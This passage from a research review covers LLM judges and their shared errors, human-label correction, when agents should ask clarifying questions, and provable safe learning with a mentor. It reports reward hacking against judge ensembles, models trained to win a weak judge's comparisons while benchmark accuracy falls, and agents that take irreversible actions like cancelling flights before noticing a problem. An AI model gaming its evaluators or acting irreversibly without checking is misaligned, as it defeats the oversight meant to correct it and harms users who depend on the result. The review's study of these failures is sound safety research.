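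A judge can also be consistent but wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge shown the same comparison again gave the same verdict 86% of the time, while two different judges agreed 76% of the time. For people, the paper cites agreement rates of 81% in one controlled test and 66% in a public one. Switching judges may therefore change more verdicts than running the same judge twice.

A strong LLM judge is probably more reliable than a small reward model on unfamiliar material. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that reasoning models generalise better to inputs unlike the training data, but take too much compute to use on every comparison. Their system sends a comparison to the judge only when the reward model is uncertain, which worked much better than sending it the same number of comparisons chosen at random. A system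 could also ask people about the comparisons that the judge can't settle.

### When a judge should pass the question on

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an AI judge must be able to detect gaps in its knowledge so that it can request guidance. Asking the judge how confident it is, though the obvious method, can fail badly.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a GPT-5.6 model descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and had it predict the results of 100 rolls of each. When the description contained no useful information, the model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When the model was told only that the die was weighted, its confidence dropped to 0.4, although its predictions were about as far off as before. With a detailed description, its predictions were almost exact and its confidence was 15.

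Lail, of the company Composo AI, proposes estimating the judge's ignorance from other evidence, such as how many human labels a case already has and how closely it resembles labelled cases. The estimate excludes uncertainty that comes from real disagreement among people, which AERO's filter also tries to exclude. Lail tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implies the second. When a tenth of the pairs were sent to people, choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the sentences, so Lail couldn't use this data to test the more ambitious part of the method.

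*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice, to buy more human labels where people disagree more. That rule suits ranking chatbots by average popularity, because the average is harder to estimate on divisive comparisons. The extra votes add little when the purpose is to find a judge's mistakes.

### Mistakes that judges share

Consulting several judges would help most if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

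An AI judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, which distorts its scores. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges favoured similar models even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, and the effect wasn't limited to models from the same family.

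Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from its size. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. An endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

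The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and sending only split votes to people would miss those mistakes. Some of them are debatable, because the sentences were deliberately ambiguous and the reading chosen by a narrow human majority isn't always the only reasonable one. But the difficulty of the sentences explained only a small part of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

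Shared mistakes matter more when an agent searches for replies that score well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. For J judges,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

The second formula doesn't contain the shared part, so disagreement among the judges measures only the errors that averaging reduces. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect the shared error. If every judge scores a reply two points too high, the scores are the same as if the reply were two points better.

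A search then favors the replies that this error overrates most. If v is the variance in the first formula, the highest-rated of K replies is overrated on average by at most √(2 × v × ln K), provided extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the shared variance and each judge's own variance are both 1. With four judges, the limit is 1.3 points for two replies and 2.9 points for 32. With infinitely many judges, the limit for 32 replies would still be 2.6 points.

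In a small test, five real judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. They picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one available. Together they did better than a single judge did on average, but no more complex method of combining their scores did significantly better than a plain average. Training against a judge can do more damage. Oh and colleagues found that chat models trained against a weak judge often won more than 90% of its comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

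### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A small set of human labels can reveal a judge's average error. The method, called prediction-powered inference, calculates

corrected average = judge's average on unlabelled cases + average of (human score − judge's score) on labelled cases

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new chat model's replies meet a written standard. An AI judge approves 7,000 of 10,000 replies, or 70%. People and the judge then assess another 200 replies, chosen at random. People approve 160 and the judge approves 140, because it wrongly rejects 30 and wrongly approves 10. The judge's approval rate is 10 percentage points too low, so the corrected figure for the model is 80%.

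The correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate much more precise. The standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, is 2.8 percentage points with the 200 human labels alone and 3.1 points, slightly worse, for the corrected figure. The best weighted average of the two gives 42% of the weight to the corrected figure and the rest to the human average, and has a standard error of 2.5 points. Reaching that precision without a judge would take about 262 human labels, so 10,000 verdicts from a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time add about as much precision as 62 more human labels.

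Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a general problem. The judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.24 and the limit is 1.32. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A model that is right 90% of the time fails on 10 replies in 100, and a judge that is right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100, as many as the failures it is supposed to count.

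High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time and provides no information. In tests on two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit on savings rises from twofold to twentyfold if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, which is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

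The theorem applies to estimating an average from randomly chosen labels. RLTHF chose its human labels selectively and used them to train a reward model, so its much larger reduction in human labeling doesn't contradict the result. The correction is also less useful for training than for evaluation, because it shows that the judge is 10 points too strict overall but not which rejected replies were good. To choose between two candidate goals, a developer would need human labels from the disagreement region, where the judge's bias may be quite different from its overall bias.

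Developers need some human labels to tell whether an AI judge is biased. If a judge usually prefers longer replies, it may be biased, or the longer replies may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that verdicts alone can't distinguish the two, but a few trusted labels can test for a bias in a particular judge and task. Among the 15 judges it tested, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the style of a reply affected verdicts far more than the order of the options did, and that a Claude model preferred shorter replies. A standard correction for length would therefore make some judges worse.

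Newer methods try to get more from a limited number of human answers. *DIAL* (2026) calibrates a panel of up to 21 judges with as few as 60 human comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) jointly chooses which human labels and judge verdicts to collect. Its method beat a rival selection rule at all 15 budget combinations tested, from 32 to 512 human labels, but its advantage shrank as the number of judge verdicts grew.

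### Which questions to delegate

The evidence best supports using AI judges to answer yes-or-no questions about a written standard, on material where people mostly agree and a random sample of human labels has confirmed the judge's accuracy. Judges can answer many more of these questions than people can, and their answers are fairly consistent. RLTHF also supports letting a model label easy comparisons in bulk, as long as people check more of the labels the model is confident about than they did in RLTHF. The evidence is much weaker for using judges to make fine distinctions or to assess replies that an agent has optimised to score well with the same judge.

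When the question is what a particular person wants, that person's answer has an authority that an AI judge's prediction lacks, however accurate the judge usually is. Alice can say that she would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye flight, and she can also change her mind. If the judge answers for her, she may never learn that the program asked.

An AI judge saves the least money on the questions that decide between goals, because so few answers are needed. The ACE agent in CoinRun needed one answer from a person, and DivDis usually needed 16 labels. Even at $10 each, 16 human labels would cost $160, which is little to pay to avoid training a system on the wrong goal. A judge saves far more on the thousands of routine comparisons that follow.

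## Software agents that can interrupt their users

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model agent preparing a quarterly report from incomplete instructions. The agent might spend 30 actions building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the mistake. But the instructions for a long task can leave out many such details, and a user who has to supply all of them might as well do the work alone.

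### What a question costs

Answering takes the user's time. It also breaks their concentration if they have turned to something else, and the agent may have to wait until they return. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put a price on each question:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

An AI judge scores each of the last two terms from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choice 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it only 56.7% of the time. People therefore seem to mind avoidable questions more than long ones. But the annotators were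 reading transcripts, so the study couldn't measure lost concentration or delay.

Frequent questions also make people pay less attention to later ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. At some point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, which could explain why they blocked so few commands but doesn't easily explain the decline.

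In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they seem to engage when there is something to decide. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review agents' code approved 27.9% of submissions early on and 42.4% once they had more experience. Some of that increase may be justified trust, but an agent that treats a habitual "yes" as evidence of what the user wants will learn the wrong thing.

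### How the value of an answer falls with time

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing separately from an agent's skill at asking. They took 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and switched off the agent's ability to ask. A message supplying the information arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. A typical message began "By the way, I should have mentioned". In two other conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

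The missing information was about the goal (what to produce), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context. The table covers two of the three task sets and shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real code.

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
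|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task raised success by 38 percentage points, while learning it at 30% raised success by only 10. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark was the first or second action. Information about the input helped less, but its benefit faded more slowly.

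Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on it)

If 60% of the agent's actions so far depend on the missing fact, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. A goal affects almost every action, while an input affects only the steps that use it. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent can rewrite its code, which may be why late answers remained useful there. Learning the goal 90% of the way through a task still raised success by 25 points, compared with 40 points at 10%.

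The paper's summary goes further, stating that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Its results don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none. The clearest case of harm is late information about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the gap is about two of 28 combinations of task and model. There is too little evidence on context to show a pattern. On the third set of tasks, which takes place in a simulated company, agents usually failed even with complete instructions, so timing could make little difference.

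The researchers then let three models decide whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each on the simulated-company tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task had something missing, so asking in about half of them isn't obviously too much. GPT-5.2's first questions came late for learning a goal, and it succeeded in 3% of sessions, against 11% for Claude. All three models have since been superseded.

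People hiring programmers also settle much of the detail early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between clients and freelancers on software jobs worth at least $4,000. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The paper's benchmark therefore has agents ask all their questions before writing any code. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted but delivered working software on only 67 of 100 tasks.

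### Asking only when the answer is worth it

The method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, called REVOIR, applies value of information to requests in ordinary language. At each turn:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as rough probabilities.
2. The model drafts questions, simulates the user's answer under each possible meaning, and updates the probabilities after each answer.
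3. It estimates how good the agent's best action would then be, and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
4. The agent asks only if the result is better than that of acting now.

The calculation also covers users who correct mistakes. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right result scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. Asking first yields 0.9. Acting without asking yields 0.5 on average if the first attempt is final, but 0.95 if the user can correct it, because half the time no correction is needed. In the tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it.

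On ambiguous factual questions where the first answer was final, two methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think generally made it ask fewer questions but did not consistently improve its accuracy.

In another test, a simulated household agent cooked for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. The examples and the way REVOIR tracks preferences probably explain that lead. Knowing when not to ask can't explain it, because the other agent had more answers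 to work with. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked while asking one-eleventh as many questions, which is better evidence for its rule for when to ask.

REVOIR asked all its cooking questions before it began to act. It can't yet mix questions freely with actions that change the world, so it doesn't solve the timing problem that Gulati and colleagues measured. It also looks only one question ahead, so it would miss cases like the shirt, where neither answer is useful without the other.

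A simple cap on the number of questions works fairly well. Zhang and colleagues tested caps with eight models on customer-service tasks:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. A rule that compared each question's expected information gain with a threshold didn't reduce it and slightly lowered performance. This isn't evidence against REVOIR, because REVOIR estimates how much an answer would improve the result.

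The right cap on questions depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points of task reward over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If one unit of the user's attention is worth three points of reward, the models that ask best should be capped at two or three questions and the others at one. However, a cap can't make an agent ask about something it has overlooked. In a shopping task, agents with no cap uncovered only 31.1% of the requirements that customers had left out.

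### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

An agent that asks about everything will never miss a necessary question, so a fair test must also include tasks it should do without asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has all it needs. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data gives it a reason to stop, and it must refuse or ask for clarification without first taking the critical action. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always stopping scores zero, and choosing between them at random would score at most 25%.

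The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the others. When the instruction was ambiguous about which action the user wanted, no model got more than 53.3% of pairs right. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and models released since then may do better.

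Some models failed because they acted too early. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. These agents had the information they needed, so an extra question earlier wouldn't necessarily have helped. The models were also no more likely to stop when the task would change something than when it only called for a report.

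In 17.8% of the tasks where they should have stopped, the agents took no critical action but didn't explain why. This does no immediate damage, but it gives the user no question to answer.

### How often coding agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions to compare how often Claude Code stopped to ask questions with how often users interrupted it. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without approval more often, which suggests they had moved from checking each action to watching for problems.

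Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons, so the categories are approximate.

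Newer public data show the opposite, with users interrupting more often than the agent asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users also corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The developers were early adopters, and the two studies may have counted questions differently, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords and test results.

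A correction doesn't prove that the agent should have asked a question. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the breakdowns, and in 44.10% of those cases it had filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. This suggests that a well-chosen question might have prevented about 12% of the breakdowns. In another 38.33%, the agent broke a rule that the developer had already stated, so it had no need to ask.

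A wrong guess is also often easy to fix in software, since the developer can read the code before using it. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of breakdowns wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage to the system. Acting first can then be better than asking, as the REVOIR example shows. Guessing is riskier for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because those actions are harder to undo.

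### What simulated users leave out

The field data come from real people, but language models played the users in the tests of REVOIR, the question caps and SWE-Clar. A simulated user answers immediately and has no other work to interrupt. The quality of its answers doesn't decline as it gets more questions, unless the researchers program it to. It also usually has a complete description of the goal, whereas real developers often refine or change a request when they see what the agent has produced. Li and colleagues also had a second model check the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them, a check that real clients' replies don't get.

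Small changes to how simulated users are instructed can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-6 Astra that checked each question against the user's earlier answers before asking it. With one question allowed, this check raised the task reward by 11.7 points when the simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which of these simulated users behaves more like a real one.

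Simulated users can also approve work too readily. In one example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a real user had asked for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and banner. The simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered image files and to one that delivered only the prompts for making them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated ones were more polite and asked more questions. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. The simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

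On factual questions, people agreed with REVOIR's simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This gives some support to the simulator's judgement of answers but doesn't show that people would welcome the agent's questions.

### Whether training can improve the timing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that current incentives mostly favour carrying on over stopping to ask. The people who rate answers for training tend to prefer confident ones, and most benchmarks reward a lucky guess. On a benchmark that gives 1 point for a finished task, an agent with a 30% chance of guessing a missing customer number earns 0.3 points on average if it guesses, and may earn nothing if it stops to ask. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number.

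Training on pairs like those in AgentAbstain would remove the advantage of always guessing, and a penalty for each question would discourage constant asking. There are signs that training can help. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and in AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were 13 and 22 points better at stopping than their predecessors. But newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping, so greater general ability doesn't by itself make a model better at stopping.

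Learning when to ask is harder, because the agent has to notice that the goal is unclear before it has done much work based on a guess. Developers could train it on the same task with the answer arriving at different points, and reward it for asking while the answer still helps. But if it trains only with simulated users, the developers must decide how heavily to penalize an interruption, and nobody has measured well how much interruptions disrupt people at work.

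Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check outside the model that blocks an action if, for instance, a required field is empty or the user hasn't authorised it. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let 75% to 92% of authorised tasks proceed. A check for empty fields wouldn't catch the error in the quarterly report, where the agent filled in the wrong date range. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for finding questions whose answers would change how a program behaves, which resembles looking for the disagreement region. With the same underlying model, the method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did, so at least part of the improvement doesn't require retraining.

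## A learner with a mentor in a world where some mistakes are permanent

Unlike most of a coding agent's mistakes, a fatal overdose can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call an irreparable mistake a catastrophe and study whether a program can learn on the job without causing one if it has a mentor to ask.

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. This is fine for slot machines, where a bad pull loses one coin. The guarantees assume that the program can recover from any mistake, for example because developers reset it after each attempt. If some mistakes are permanent, trying the wrong behaviour once may be fatal, and the program can't identify that behaviour beforehand.

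The usual standard of success, that an algorithm's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, is also too weak because small risks add up. A program with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 steps without one.

### A program that can ask a doctor

Suppose a hospital program has to choose a low or a high dose of a drug for each new patient, based on a blood measurement between 0 and 1. Too little can kill a very sick patient and too much can kill a mildly ill one, so neither dose is always safe.

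In Plaut and colleagues' model, the program can choose the dose itself or ask a mentor, here a doctor. The doctor says what dose they would give this patient, and the patient receives it. The program can't ask about imaginary patients. It also never learns how risky a dose was, because the hospital sees only whether a patient died.

Each step has some probability m of passing without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product:

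chance of avoiding catastrophe = m1 × m2 × … × mT

The added risk is the doctor's product minus the program's. If the doctor alone would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the program a 97% chance, the added risk is two percentage points. The goal is for both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the program asks to go to zero as T grows.

The program also needs a way to draw conclusions about patients it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

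added risk from reusing the doctor's answer about another patient ≤ L × distance between the two patients

The fixed number L limits how fast the risk can change. If L is 1, giving a patient at 0.422 the dose that the doctor chose for one at 0.421 adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Without this limit, any departure from the doctor's choice could be certain to kill the patient. The program would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even when the doctor's rule is fairly simple.

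### A doctor whose rule is too complicated

Plaut and colleagues prove that, with local generalization alone, any program that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the range of measurements into narrow strips and lets the right dose vary from strip to strip without any pattern, so an answer about one strip gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million patients, 10,000 strips and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 strips never get a question, so the program has to guess there, and it gives about 450,000 patients the wrong dose. Each wrong dose adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, but together they reduce the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000.

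With a million strips, local generalization would make the risk from each wrong guess so small that the program would avoid catastrophe at least 60% of the time. The proof therefore uses many more strips than questions but far fewer strips than patients.

### When the program asks

A program can do much better if the doctor's rule is simple. For situations that lie along a line, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that divides the range into g equal intervals:

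1. If the doctor has never answered a question about a patient in the current interval, ask.
2. Otherwise, give the dose from the earlier answer.
3. Once an interval has come up T/g times, split it in half. A half that contains no earlier question needs a new one.

With 10,000 patients and 1,000 intervals, each interval is 0.001 wide. Suppose the first patient measures 0.4213, and the doctor chooses the low dose. The next patient measures 0.4218, so the program gives the low dose without asking. A patient at 0.7032 is far from both, so the program asks the doctor again. After ten patients between 0.421 and 0.422, the program splits that interval in half. It keeps the doctor's answer for the lower half and asks again when the next patient falls in the upper half.

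If the doctor switches to the high dose at 0.6004, only the interval around that point can produce a wrong dose. Each patient there adds at most L/g to the risk, and at most T/g patients arrive before the interval splits, for a total of L × T/g². The next interval around the switch is half as wide and so adds at most half as much, and so on. The sum can't exceed 2 × L × T/g². The theorem states a slightly looser limit:

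added risk ≤ 2 × L × K × T / g²

K is the number of stretches over which the doctor's choice stays the same, so K is 2 if the choice switches once. The program asks at most 5g questions. The table sets L to 1 and g to T^(3/4).

| Patients | Most questions | Limit on added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 4% |
| 1 million | 158,000 (16%) | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 5 million (5%) | 0.04% |

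The total risk falls as the number of patients grows because the program is given that number in advance and uses narrower intervals for a longer run. For a fixed number of patients, doubling the number of intervals doubles the limit on questions and cuts the limit on risk to a quarter. With a million patients and at most 20,000 questions, the limit on added risk would be 25%.

The kitchen robot found its cut-off with about 16 questions, but the owner's rule was known to be a cut-off, and the plates arrived at random. Here an opponent may choose the patients and could always present one in the remaining gap, so a program that asked about every case in the disagreement region might never stop. The interval algorithm can stop because a wrong dose in a very narrow interval adds almost no risk.

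The main algorithm handles situations described by n measurements. It keeps a list of rules the doctor might be following, each with a weight. At randomly chosen steps it asks the doctor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have chosen differently. At the other steps it draws a rule, favouring those with more weight, and finds the patient on record most similar to the current one for whom the doctor chose the dose the rule proposes. If the two patients are too different, it asks the doctor. Otherwise it follows the rule.

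The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how much each one adds to the risk. With one measurement and a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the program makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 1%. The program asks for help about 10% of the time. Both percentages go to zero as T grows.

This guarantee requires that the doctor's rule belong to a known set with finite VC dimension and that patients not cluster too tightly in any small range. If an opponent chooses the patients, the set must instead have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Ordinary learning, where no mistake is fatal, works under the same conditions.

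### From avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward

In the dosing example, the program's treatment of one patient doesn't affect which patient arrives next. In many jobs, though, an agent's actions determine what it faces next, and it has to do more than avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such environments.

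Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without help the agent can only guess which is which. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees measure performance only from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because no action there would be better.

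Their proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Start with an ordinary learner that sees the right action after every step. Let it ask at only k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learn from those. The limit on its mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k.
2. Add the similarity check, so that the learner also asks in unfamiliar situations. The total added risk is then at most L × the similarity threshold × the number of mistakes.
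3. Use the same program, unchanged, in an environment where its actions have lasting effects. The reward it loses is at most T + 1 times the limit on added risk from step 2.

The last step is surprising because avoiding catastrophe doesn't usually ensure a high reward. A robot that never moves, for example, may be safe but useless. The step works because the program never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit on added risk therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions based on the chance of moving into particular situations, which lets them show that the program is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in good situations at each step. Adding up the small differences over T steps gives the factor of roughly T.

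Since the added risk itself goes to zero, the average reward lost per step does too. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many situations, permanent mistakes and no resets. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that works without a measure of distance. It starts with a set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β, and chooses the policy whose worst score across those models is highest.

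Suppose a medical agent is considering a drug nobody has used before. It assigns 90% probability to a model that predicts a score of 0.9 for the drug, and 7% to a model that predicts the drug would permanently ruin everything, which scores 0. Both models predict 0.6 for the usual treatment. If β is 80%, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the drug. If β is 95%, it considers both and keeps to the usual treatment.

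To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this score beats its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case score is 0, because every option might then be ruinous. Suppose the mentor would score 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The more cautious agent, with its worst-case score of 0.6, then has a 15% chance of deferring.

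Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. The agent can also do better. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the reward of 1 more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any event E that isn't too complex to detect, the agent's set includes a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the evidence can't favour the true model over this one, because the two make the same predictions. If β is high enough to keep the disaster model in play, causing E has a worst-case score of 0, so the agent avoids E or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

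(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c × w is that of the disaster model. If c × w is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β above 99.99%.

Nobody has to list the bad events in advance, which is a major advantage over hand-written safety rules. But the same reasoning makes the agent equally wary of harmless or welcome events that have never happened. The agent's set of models must also include a true model of the world, and the calculations are feasible only when the models are very simple. Cohen and Hutter don't show how quickly the agent comes to perform as well as the mentor, but Plaut and colleagues do.

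### What the guarantees assume

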